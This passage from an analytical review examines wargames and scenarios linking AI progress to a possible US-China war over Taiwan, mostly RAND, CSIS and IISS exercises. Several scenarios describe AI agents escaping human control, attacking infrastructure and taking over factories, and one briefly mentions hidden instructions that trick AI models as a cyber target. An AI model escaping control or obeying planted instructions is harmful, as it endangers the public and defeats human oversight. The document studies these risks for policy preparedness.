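Sentient Futures found that all its runs moved towards a major war between the United States and China. This supports the finding from *Intelligence Rising* that a close AI race can encourage military conflict. However, the organisers chose the players for their potential influence on the animal movement, and described their scenario as an amateur forecast.

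Taiwan does not appear in the report, even though chips were central to the dispute. The Chinese team may have threatened the island and the authors left it out as irrelevant to animal welfare, or perhaps nobody at the exercise thought of it.

### AI in three imagined Taiwan wars

The IISS workshop approached the problem from the military side. In *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict*, Boyd, Gady and Nouwens (2023) wrote three scenarios in which China attacks or blockades Taiwan, and asked experts whether the behaviour in them was plausible. The experts discussed the scenarios but made no moves, so the workshop was not a wargame.

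| Year | Technology in the scenario | What China does | Discussion of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Little new technology in service | Blockades Taiwan after a Chinese aircraft carrier explodes | None |
| 2032 | Clear American advantage, while China's AI research struggles | Invades Taiwan and attacks American bases | Little on how it would affect Beijing's decision |
| 2037 | Clear Chinese advantage, including AI for cyberattacks and military command | Bombards Taiwan until it surrenders | Detailed, with disagreement about how soon new systems would work |

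In the 2032 scenario, China launches a preventive attack on Taiwan, partly because of AI. Purges have removed several leading figures from China's research effort, and others have left the country. China's armed forces fear that the United States will be far ahead in military AI by the middle of the century. The leadership also fears a permanent American military presence on the island, and decides that it must take Taiwan now or never.

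The participants found the attack unusual. They expected China to start with a blockade, move on to missile and air strikes, and invade only if those failed. They also thought China's chance of a successful invasion might peak around 2030. But they spent little time on whether falling behind in technology would make Beijing act sooner. Boyd and colleagues considered some effect on Chinese confidence logical, but this was their own inference, not a finding of the group.

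In the 2037 scenario, China uses AI to coordinate its forces, operate uncrewed aircraft and vessels, and write malware that changes its form. Taiwan surrenders before any Chinese troops land. The participants expected AI and quantum technology to affect warfare in the 2030s more than any other general-purpose technologies. For instance, drones that recognise targets could find Taiwan's small, well-hidden air defence systems and remove one of the island's current advantages. Some participants doubted that armed forces could soon use quantum sensors to detect submarines.

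AI did not change the outcome of any scenario during the workshop, because each scenario already set out how its war began and unfolded. The 2037 scenario combined a Chinese lead in technology with weak American alliances, poor access to bases and a distracted president. Even if the story is believable, it can't show whether AI was responsible for the Chinese victory.

Boyd and colleagues concluded that most emerging technologies would do little to change the military balance within 15 years, because armed forces take so long to test and buy weapons. They expected the forces of 2037 to look much like those of 2027. Beliefs about the future balance could affect decisions sooner. China might wait if it expected to gain an advantage, or attack early if it expected the United States to pull ahead.

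The AI Futures Project instead assumes that change will be fast. A superintelligence might design weapons faster than people can, but factories would still have to build them and soldiers would have to learn to use them. Neither exercise tested how much of the usual delay would remain. The IISS scenarios are also dated, since the one for 2027 assumes that a Democrat won the 2024 American presidential election.

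### An AI system as the opponent

On 21 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives played the US government in a CSIS exercise against Red Kraken, an AI agent that played the Chinese government. The players included three Republican and two Democratic members, according to the defence news outlet Defense One (2026). The scenario begins in the summer of 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan, and American officials don't know whether China is applying pressure, starting a blockade or preparing to invade.

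In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets for cyberattack. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways. The other five involved the AI systems that increasingly help run transport, and included software that plans deliveries and hidden instructions that trick an AI model into misbehaving. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than its opponent did.

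Red Kraken first attacked West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. It later targeted logistics software, and finally undefended AI tools that forecast demand and schedule cargo. China could delay American forces by corrupting these tools' data, without openly destroying anything.

This exercise links AI directly to a Taiwan conflict, but the AI involved is close to what exists in 2026. The published account mentions no race to AGI and no player representing an AI company. The exercise also stopped before the fighting, so it can't show whether a few days' delay at the ports would have changed a war. In CSIS's invasion game, such a delay would last about one turn.

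The order of play favoured the attacker, because the American team placed its defences first and Red Kraken then looked for the gaps. Real defenders also have to protect many targets at once, but they can hide some of their preparations, so a real attacker may not know which port or program is exposed.

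## What do players in the role of the US government do when an AI crisis involves China?

The members of Congress who faced Red Kraken had to manage a military crisis that also involved AI. In RAND's "Day After" AGI exercises, the crisis begins with AI, and players acting as senior American officials must decide what to do about China. Many favoured aggressive measures when they feared that China was gaining a lasting lead in AI, and a military response if China had attacked the United States. When they thought an AI had escaped human control, they wanted China's help.

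### How a Day After exercise works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level body that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Each player represents the interests of one post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

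A session takes two hours and has two turns. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, discuss options drawn up by their fictional staffs, and recommend a response to the president. The organisers then advance the scenario, usually by making the crisis worse, and the players advise again. At the end, they reconsider their first recommendation. In some runs, they also discuss what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis.

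The organisers write both turns before play begins, so the players' first recommendation does not change the events of the second turn. Nobody plays the Chinese government, so if the committee recommends sending warships to the Taiwan Strait, it never finds out how China responds. The results are therefore evidence of what people advise under pressure, but not of whether their advice would work.

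Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts search the notes for the questions that decided the players' advice, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wanted ready in advance. Smith and colleagues report the number of runs in which some topics came up, but not how many players held each view.

Because the sessions are short and players need no preparation, RAND can repeat a scenario with different people. By autumn 2025 it had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven, who describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND Europe and two partners have since used the method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

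### What players would risk to be first

In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has crossed what it says is the threshold for AGI.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players had to judge whether either claim was credible. They also debated what was holding American AI companies back. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a chance to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

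Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but weaken crisis stability, which is both sides' confidence that neither will gain by attacking first.

Two players who agree about the danger of war can still give the president opposite advice if they disagree about how long a US lead in AGI would last. Suppose an operation against the Chinese programme would raise the chance that the United States gets AGI first by 10 percentage points, but also raise the chance of war by 5 points. A player who values a lasting lead at 100 and counts a war as a loss of 100 would expect to gain 10 and lose 5, and so would support the operation. A player who counts war as the same loss but thinks China would catch up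 within a year, and so values the lead at only 20, would expect to gain 2 and lose 5, and would oppose it.

Players were also divided by their views on AI safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up American work. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. In their summary of the results, Predd and colleagues do not report which view was more common. The organisers created much of the urgency by giving China a one-year deadline and then introducing an American company that might already have succeeded.

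The plan to speed up American AI depends on Taiwan, though this is an inference and not a finding of the exercise. An AI company that receives more capital will spend much of it on processors from TSMC, so a player who wants to win the AI race has an extra reason to protect Taiwan's fabs.

Players were more openly aggressive in a second scenario, Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times in 2025. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's results, describes how American intelligence discovers LING MAO, a Chinese AI system that can analyse, write and repair software. China uses it to fix weaknesses in its own networks, and American spies begin to lose access they have had for years. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. The evidence points to China but doesn't prove it was responsible.

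Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or exploit remaining access to Chinese networks before losing it. Others suggested using intelligence operations to obtain the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power. They were willing to risk Chinese retaliation even though they lacked reliable intelligence about what the system could do or how far comparable American models had progressed.

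The scenarios probably explain part of the difference in the players' advice. China's programme in Two Moonshots is a plan that may fail, so the government can wait a few weeks and learn more. In Cyber Surprise, the United States loses more of its access each week it waits. The support for sabotage is better evidence of how officials might react when they are losing an opportunity than of how they would treat Chinese AI progress in general. The newsletter article also gives no figures for how many players supported each measure.

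RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that belief in a decisive first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because an all-out race driven by it poses serious risks to American security. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient, which they expect to help deter conflict without disrupting American progress. If players trusted that the United States could withstand a Chinese breakthrough, they would have less reason to attack before one happened.

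Pressure to keep up with China also appeared in games about jobs and the economy. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 of these games. Players worried that adopting AI faster could worsen instability at home and that slowing down would make the United States lose economic and geopolitical ground, and they found no easy way to avoid both problems.

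### When players did not know who was responsible

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The players don't know who is behind it until a week later in the story, when they learn that AI agents acting without human control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

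RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Before the players learned the truth, their preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | What players wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond firmly enough to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing: China is the enemy |
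| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks before the agent spreads further | Rapid cooperation |

The players considered these responses mutually exclusive. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while also asking it to cooperate closely against an AI. They were also more inclined to act aggressively when they feared further attacks.

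Players in every run therefore wanted the government to invest in quickly identifying who is behind an AI-enabled attack. The scenario strongly influenced this result by hiding the attacker in the first turn and revealing an unexpected one in the second. Anyone who had just recommended mobilising against China would naturally want better evidence. The incompatibility of the responses is more informative because it came from the players' own reasoning about China and would still matter if investigators could identify the attacker in a day instead of a week.

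Regardless of who was responsible, the players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that an attacker might control, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. After learning about the rogue AI, they wanted to fight back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. In all four runs, they considered cooperation with China vital and wanted the two governments to set up a back channel on rogue AI before any crisis.

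Players were unsure who the attacker was in other scenarios as well. In Cyber Surprise, they never established whether the Chinese government had ordered the attacks, LING MAO had escaped its operators' control or somebody else was exploiting the confusion. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also includes Cyber Surprise, so the organisers took the possibility of an escaped AI seriously. Many players recommended sabotage without knowing who or what was behind the attacks. If LING MAO had escaped, an American attack on it could have looked to Beijing like an attack on China, when both governments needed to contain it.

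RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) describes a slower crisis in which China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI, and later physically attacks AI infrastructure. Over seven games, players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence and to agree on who was responsible in time to respond effectively.

In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. Players mainly lacked early warning, and they ranked better biological surveillance as their most important need. They also wanted better ways to monitor who was acquiring such weapons, and debated at what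 point the United States should escalate.

By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 Robot Insurgency players were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had 11 analysts and one person with government experience. The fourth run had only current and former officials, but Smith and colleagues don't compare its results with those of the other three. Such a comparison would help show whether people who have held these jobs are more or less willing to confront China.

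### Who brought up Taiwan?

The Robot Insurgency scenario does not mention Taiwan. In its first turn, the government considers military options against states suspected of the cyberattack, so the organisers introduced the general idea of a military response. The players then named the Taiwan Strait as a place where China might act next. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the US was distracted by the cyberattack.

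In Cyber Surprise, the organisers rather than the players introduced Taiwan. Crippling cyber disruptions hit the island just before a major typhoon, threatening chip production and communications. The newsletter article reports no decision by the players about protecting the fabs or helping Taiwan. The advice it reports from them is mostly about LING MAO and how to prepare for such a crisis.

| | Robot Insurgency | Cyber Surprise |
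|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Raised by players | In the scenario |
| Threat to chip production | Absent | In the scenario |
| Military response to China | In the scenario as an option; players linked it to the Taiwan Strait | No military deployment in the newsletter's account |
| Cooperation with China | Wanted by players if terrorists or a rogue AI were responsible | Not in the newsletter's account |

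The players' concern about the Taiwan Strait is modest but useful evidence that people advising an American president might connect an AI attack at home with a possible war in Asia without being prompted about Taiwan. It doesn't show that they would send forces there. Smith and colleagues don't say in how many runs players made the connection, and they also mention the South China Sea.

RAND's earlier semiconductor exercise was entirely about the loss of chips, so its players could hardly ignore them. The typhoon in Cyber Surprise better tested whether officials preoccupied with a Chinese AI system would also pay attention to the fabs. A short disruption to the fabs would have little immediate effect on existing data centres, so the players could reasonably have dealt with the cyberattacks first, but a long one would weaken the American companies they were relying on to keep up with LING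 MAO.

### Handling both crises at once

Neither Robot Insurgency nor Cyber Surprise includes a Chinese blockade or invasion, so we can only infer from them how a government would manage an AI crisis and a Taiwan war together.

One of the two crises could lead to the other. US intelligence believes that China is not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. But China might change its mind if it saw American networks failing and American leaders distracted. The Robot Insurgency players feared this kind of opportunism. American officials might also provoke a crisis by moving forces to prevent one. Defense One reports that the members of Congress who faced Red Kraken debated whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis.

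A Taiwan crisis would also make it harder to identify a rogue AI. Suppose that in peacetime, officials consider China and a rogue AI equally likely to be behind a cyberattack. They then find technical evidence that is twice as likely if an AI is responsible than if China is. The probability that China did it falls to one third. If the same attack happened during a blockade of Taiwan, officials might start out thinking that China was four times as likely as an AI to be responsible. The same evidence would then leave China twice as likely as an AI, with a probability of two thirds. Their suspicion would be reasonable, because China would have a strong motive to disrupt an American deployment. But if they were wrong, they would treat the AI's attack as an act of war by China when they needed China's help.

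US leaders might not have time to find out who was behind a cyberattack. The players in Robot Insurgency learned who was responsible after a week because the organisers chose that interval. The CSIS invasion game suggests that the United States must join the defence of Taiwan within days to succeed. If China had openly invaded, the president could decide to fight without knowing who was behind the cyberattack. But if China's coastguard had only begun to stop ships, the cyberattack might be the strongest apparent evidence that Beijing wanted a war, and it would be more valuable to wait for a reliable answer about who was responsible.

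Some measures that seem safe in an AI crisis could weaken the defence of Taiwan. The Robot Insurgency players wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure before an AI could take control of it. In a war, the armed forces would need ports, railways and logistics software to move troops and ammunition to the Pacific. If the American government shut these down as a precaution, it could delay troops and ammunition as much as the Chinese cyberattacks on ports did in the Red Kraken exercise.

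The sabotage that players favoured in Cyber Surprise could also have a military drawback. In the CSIS invasion game, American cyberattacks on Chinese ports could briefly slow the landings. Similar access to Chinese networks might be useful against an AI system, but using it could reveal it to China, which could then block it. A committee dealing only with the AI crisis might use up access that commanders were saving for a war over Taiwan. If the Chinese AI system was already repairing those networks, the commanders would face the same pressure to act early. Beijing might interpret either group's operation as the start of an American attack.

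Another RAND game, *Inverted Rook* (2026), gives some evidence of how American authorities would cope with a distant war and trouble at home, though a rogue AI doesn't cause the trouble. National security leaders, emergency managers and infrastructure operators work through crises such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan during which hackers attack American banks and the power grid. *Inverted Rook* concluded that emergency services designed for short disasters could break down if the emergencies dragged on and states held back their resources. It also found that uncertainty about whether failures were deliberate would slow the federal response unless the government had decided beforehand who could act.

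An earlier RAND exercise, described in *Strategic Information Warfare*, placed an attack on information systems inside a major regional military crisis. It used the Day After method, which began in studies of nuclear proliferation. RAND also has a game about how AGI affects relations between states, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025). A version of Robot Insurgency that opened with Chinese ships blockading Taiwan would show whether players still wanted Beijing's help against a rogue AI, and what they would offer for it.

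## Could AI progress itself prompt an attack on Taiwan?

AI progress could prompt an attack on Taiwan, but Chinese leaders would have to hold several beliefs at once, and no public evidence shows that they do. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, American players considered measures against a Chinese programme that seemed close to AGI. Chinese leaders could similarly fear American AI progress and attack Taiwan to deprive US companies of chips. Chinese teams in *Intelligence Rising* sometimes seized TSMC's fabs for this reason, but the players making those decisions were mostly Western. The other evidence comes from written scenarios and theories about why states go to war.

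### The case for an early attack

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, explain why the AI race might give Beijing a new motive to attack Taiwan. The United States has a narrow lead in AI models that depends largely on chips from Taiwan. American export controls keep the best of these chips from China, so China has less to lose than it once did if the fabs close. An attack would also serve Beijing's much older aim of unification.

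Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that this opportunity may not last. They think TSMC's American sites are unlikely to make the United States meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, which fits TSMC's plan to package chips in Arizona by 2029. Once those sites can supply American companies, closing the Taiwanese fabs would do much less damage to American AI, so a government that wanted to slow the United States this way would have a reason to act soon.

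*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar argument through a scenario called "Mushroom Cloud Computing". The American lead in AI grows while export controls deny China advanced chips. China's leaders fear economic strangulation, a weaker hold on power at home and permanent inferiority. They might respond by trying much harder to control Taiwan, including by threatening military action, and the conflict could escalate uncontrollably. The scenario does not describe an invasion or the state of the fabs afterwards.

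The RAND researchers chose their eight scenarios for their potential impact rather than their likelihood, and revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. Mushroom Cloud Computing therefore describes a possible chain of events without estimating how likely it is. Two of its historical precedents, the 2003 US invasion of Iraq and the sabotage of Iranian nuclear facilities with the Stuxnet computer worm, are also weak. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas China would risk a war with the nuclear-armed United States.

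Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 is a closer parallel, because Japan attacked a stronger country that was restricting its access to vital supplies. Pavel and colleagues point out that China, unlike Japan at the time, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, both of which might restrain it.

Taiwan plays a smaller part in *AI 2027*. In its summary, China falls behind in 2026, largely because it lacks compute, and sends all the chips it can make, or smuggle from Taiwan, to one huge data centre. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, the Chinese leadership in the scenario considers invading or blockading Taiwan, but only in response to the American advantage in compute. In another online scenario, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China is short of compute and invades in late 2026.

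These scenarios rely on three beliefs that Chinese leaders would need to hold:

- The United States will gain an advantage through AI that China cannot later overcome.
- Cutting off Taiwan's chips would prevent this in time.
- A war would leave China better off than any bargain it could get.

Even if Chinese leaders had a 50% chance of holding each belief, given that they held the ones before it, the chance that they held all three would be only one in eight. They could still attack Taiwan without any of these beliefs, but AI would not be the reason.

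### Would Beijing expect a lasting American lead?

Some American statements could encourage that fear. The AI company Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in staying ahead, has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading export controls and copying the abilities of American models. Even a temporary lead might worry a Chinese official who expected AI to transform military power within that time.

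Beijing might also consider AGI less important than Silicon Valley does. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority in China but is not the main goal of the AI community there, and might never be. The Chinese government has put more emphasis on using AI in areas such as robotics. CNAS also argues that a country with AGI might fail to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost. A Chinese leader who shared this view could let the United States reach AGI first, and then compete over how to use it.

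*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question in five papers for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. One contributor, Karl Mueller, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower" that lets American companies pay for the breakthroughs, obtains the results through espionage, and tries to put them to better use. An attack that stopped American research would then deprive China of something it hoped to copy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. They add that uncertainty about the size and duration of any lead would discourage dramatic action.

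James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that even a large American lead would threaten China's survival. He argues that AGI is unlikely to enable a first strike that reliably destroys another country's nuclear forces, or a defence that stops every weapon. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. China has far more nuclear weapons than North Korea and could keep this protection even if it lost the AI race.

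Fearon's argument is less reassuring for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. He guesses that AGI would favour the defender in conventional wars, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. An invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would be very exposed. Chinese leaders might therefore feel safe at home but still fear that American AI would soon put Taiwan out of reach. That would give them a reason to attack early, even if they dismissed talk of American world domination.

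The answer depends on what Beijing believes, and outsiders know little about that. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick consider it debatable whether Xi Jinping thinks AGI is imminent, though they say that faster American progress and more heated rhetoric could change his mind. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether rapid progress would increase the danger. Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty is most dangerous because states assume the worst about each other, so a quick and fairly transparent race might be safer. Brundage fears that the balance could seem to shift within weeks or months, leaving governments little time to check whether their fears are justified.

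Transparency would make an attack less likely if it showed Beijing that the American lead was smaller than it had feared. If the lead really was enormous, clearer information could make a preventive attack more tempting. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest when the two countries are fairly close in AI capability.

### Would losing Taiwan's chips stop American AI in time?

A cut-off would slow the growth of American compute without ending its lead over China. Suppose American companies own 75 of the world's 100 units of compute and China owns 10. In the earlier example, 8 new units arrive each month and Taiwan makes 90% of them. If Taiwan's fabs close, about 0.5 units a month still come from Huawei and 0.3 from elsewhere. After a year, the United States would have at most 79 units and China about 16, so the American lead would shrink from 7.5 times China's compute to about 5 times.

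China would also lose its supply of smuggled Taiwanese chips. In *AI 2027*, a blockade of Taiwan would cut off a source of chips for China's main data centre. China would gain in relative terms only if Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could expand faster than the factories available to American companies.

Washington could also respond by pooling the chips American companies already have, so an attack meant to slow the leading American project could speed it up at first. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an online essay based on the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that an invasion would cut the flow of new compute to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18. But it adds that the government might then give the leading company its rivals' compute, multiplying that company's total by 2.5. If compute normally doubles every nine months, the company would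 otherwise need about a year to grow that much.

Seizing the fabs would be more useful to China than closing them, if they survived. The essay on war timelines says that one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry in a shooting war. It also doubts that many of TSMC's engineers would cooperate after an invasion, even if the buildings survived, and some of those engineers have knowledge that few others share. Most likely, everyone would lose Taiwan's output.

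The length of the interruption is also uncertain. The essay cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A 20-month interruption would delay American AI projects, while a 15-year one would change the whole world economy, including China's. A leader who wanted only to delay American AI could not choose which of these would happen.

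For a government that wants to slow its rival, however, Taiwan's leading-edge fabs are a more practical target than American data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The fabs are fewer and closer to China, and attacking them would not mean attacking American territory.

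Such an attack would be hard to time. The RAND essay points out that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war. Several years before AGI, China would have only weak evidence of an American breakthrough, but if it waits for strong evidence, a chip shortage may come too late, as in the endgame of *Intelligence Rising*. The argument for attacking is most convincing between these points, when the United States has a visible lead but still needs much more compute to reach its goal.

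### Why not strike a bargain?

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. Theorists of bargaining and war try to explain why governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. One explanation is a fast-changing balance of power, because the country that expects to grow stronger cannot easily convince the other that it will not use its strength later.

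Suppose China and the United States are competing over something worth 100 points, including Taiwan's future and influence in Asia. Each side has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 15 points by fighting. Each can therefore expect 35 points from war (50 − 15). Any agreement that gives China between 35 and 65 points is better for both than war.

Now suppose that, once American companies develop AGI, China's chance of winning will drop to 15%. A later war would be worth 70 points to the United States (85 − 15), so it would then concede at most 30 points to avoid one. China can get 35 by fighting now. If China cannot trust a promise of 50 points to last, it may choose war even though both sides would be better off if the promise were kept.

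The result changes if China expects to lose a war today. With a 25% chance of winning, fighting is worth only 10 points, less than the 30 it might get from a later agreement. China lost most runs of the CSIS invasion game, so a Chinese general who trusted those results would have less reason to recommend an early attack. The percentages and point values here are invented, but a preventive war generally makes most sense to a country that has a good chance of winning now and expects to lose that chance soon.

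Mueller says that discussions of AI and war often stop at the motive. A leader also has to decide that force will work and is worth the risk, which means that deterrence must fail. Leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war, and major wars between great powers are obviously damaging. But desperation can make a bad plan look acceptable if the alternative looks worse. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, when desperation led a state into a disastrous war, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate.

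The United States could try to make not attacking Taiwan more attractive to China. Mueller suggests joint AI development, technology exchanges, greater transparency, or even leaving American AI facilities vulnerable so that China could punish the United States for breaking a promise. He notes that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Regular chip sales could be one such reward, but they would also help China catch up. CNAS instead advises Washington to ensure that American technology does not aid China's AI development.

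Taiwan's fabs already give Beijing some of the leverage that Mueller describes. As long as American AI depends on them, China can threaten to cut off the supply if Washington misuses its lead, and may feel less need to attack first. As production moves to Arizona, China will lose that leverage. The United States therefore has a reason to combine the move with some other reassurance to China, though it would be hard to win support in Washington for any reassurance that leaves American companies exposed.

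*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines the wider question of whether AGI would tempt states to go to war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that a country is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If the United States reached AGI first, a preventive attack by the United States on China's AI programme would therefore be more likely than one by China. Taiwan could still become involved if China retaliated there.

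Beijing also has reasons unrelated to AI to attack Taiwan or to hold off. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027, and a Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028. China may also expect slower growth and an ageing population to weaken it relative to the United States. A fragile economy, high youth unemployment, corruption scandals in the armed forces and a lack of combat experience all weigh against an attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who make the case for an AI motive, still expect such political considerations to matter most.

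### A war for other reasons

The same older reasons could start a war while AI is advancing fastest, yet AI forecasts tend to leave out this possibility. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, even the AI Futures Project's forecasts that are supposed to take everything into account don't mention a conflict. In a scenario the essay cites, China blockades Taiwan in 2034, and only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development.

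If the chance of a war over Taiwan is 3% each year, the chance of at least one war in five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. The 3% is only an illustration, and other forecasts are much higher. When the essay appeared, users of Manifold, a prediction site that mainly uses play money, put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These odds imply a risk of about 10% a year in 2028 and 2029 if no invasion happens by the end of 2027.

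| Time until decisive AI progress | War first, at 3% a year | War first, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 10% |
| 5 years | 14% | 41% |
| 10 years | 26% | 65% |

The Manifold odds should be treated with caution. The essay gives Xi's age as 72, so the odds date from June 2026 at the latest. Its author thought 22% might be a bit high, and US intelligence agencies believe China is not planning to invade in 2027. But the odds probably don't count a blockade, and the essay found higher odds for more limited conflicts. The true annual risk could be well below 10% and still be too large to ignore.

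The date of decisive AI progress is just as uncertain. In the Perry World House papers, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, Vaynman and Volpe expected it around the early to mid-2030s, and Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away. A war is more likely to come first if decisive progress arrives later.

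AI forecasters can reasonably omit a war if they think it unlikely. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in five years, and a war before then would delay it by three years. If the chance of war is 3% a year, it adds only about five months to the average date. At 10% a year, it adds about 15 months. Forecasters would still do better to give separate estimates with and without a war, because the average combines a world in which AGI arrives in five years with one in which it takes eight.

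If fear of American AI raised the annual risk of war from 3% to 4%, the chance of a war within five years would rise from 14% to 18%, and older causes would still account for most of the danger. A war that began for other reasons could also spread to the AI industry. Mueller points out that either country might attack the other's AI sector to weaken it or force concessions.

### Taiwan and the AI talks in late 2026

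The military danger remains, even though the two governments have begun to talk about AI. In August 2026, the Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American think tank, reported that gridlock in Taiwan's legislature had delayed advanced air defences. Taiwan's main military research institute had just given details of a new ballistic missile interceptor that could become central to a planned air defence system.

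Analysts disagree about whether China could carry out an invasion. War on the Rocks' *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (2026) criticises those who think it is beyond China's reach. The article mentions civilian ferries adapted to launch amphibious vehicles, hardened air bases and a rapidly growing missile force. These preparations would be useful whatever Beijing's reason for attacking, so they are little help in judging whether AI is one of its reasons.

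The talks on AI have moved faster. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after another summit, Washington had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement used a plainer name, the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

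A US-China channel for AI incidents, like the back channel that players wanted in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, could help both governments work out whether an AI has escaped human control. It would do less to avert a preventive attack, which starts with a belief about the future balance of power. CNAS advises the United States to ensure that its talks with China cover the possible arrival of AGI. The most useful subject for reducing the risk of an attack on Taiwan would be what each government would do if the other seemed about to reach AGI.

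## What happens when AI systems advise or replace players in a simulated Taiwan crisis?

Governments may rely on AI in a Taiwan crisis even if nobody is close to AGI. To see what might happen, researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, play through the same simulated crisis as humans, or have given human players an AI adviser. The models escalated in some games but not in others, and the design of the game seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

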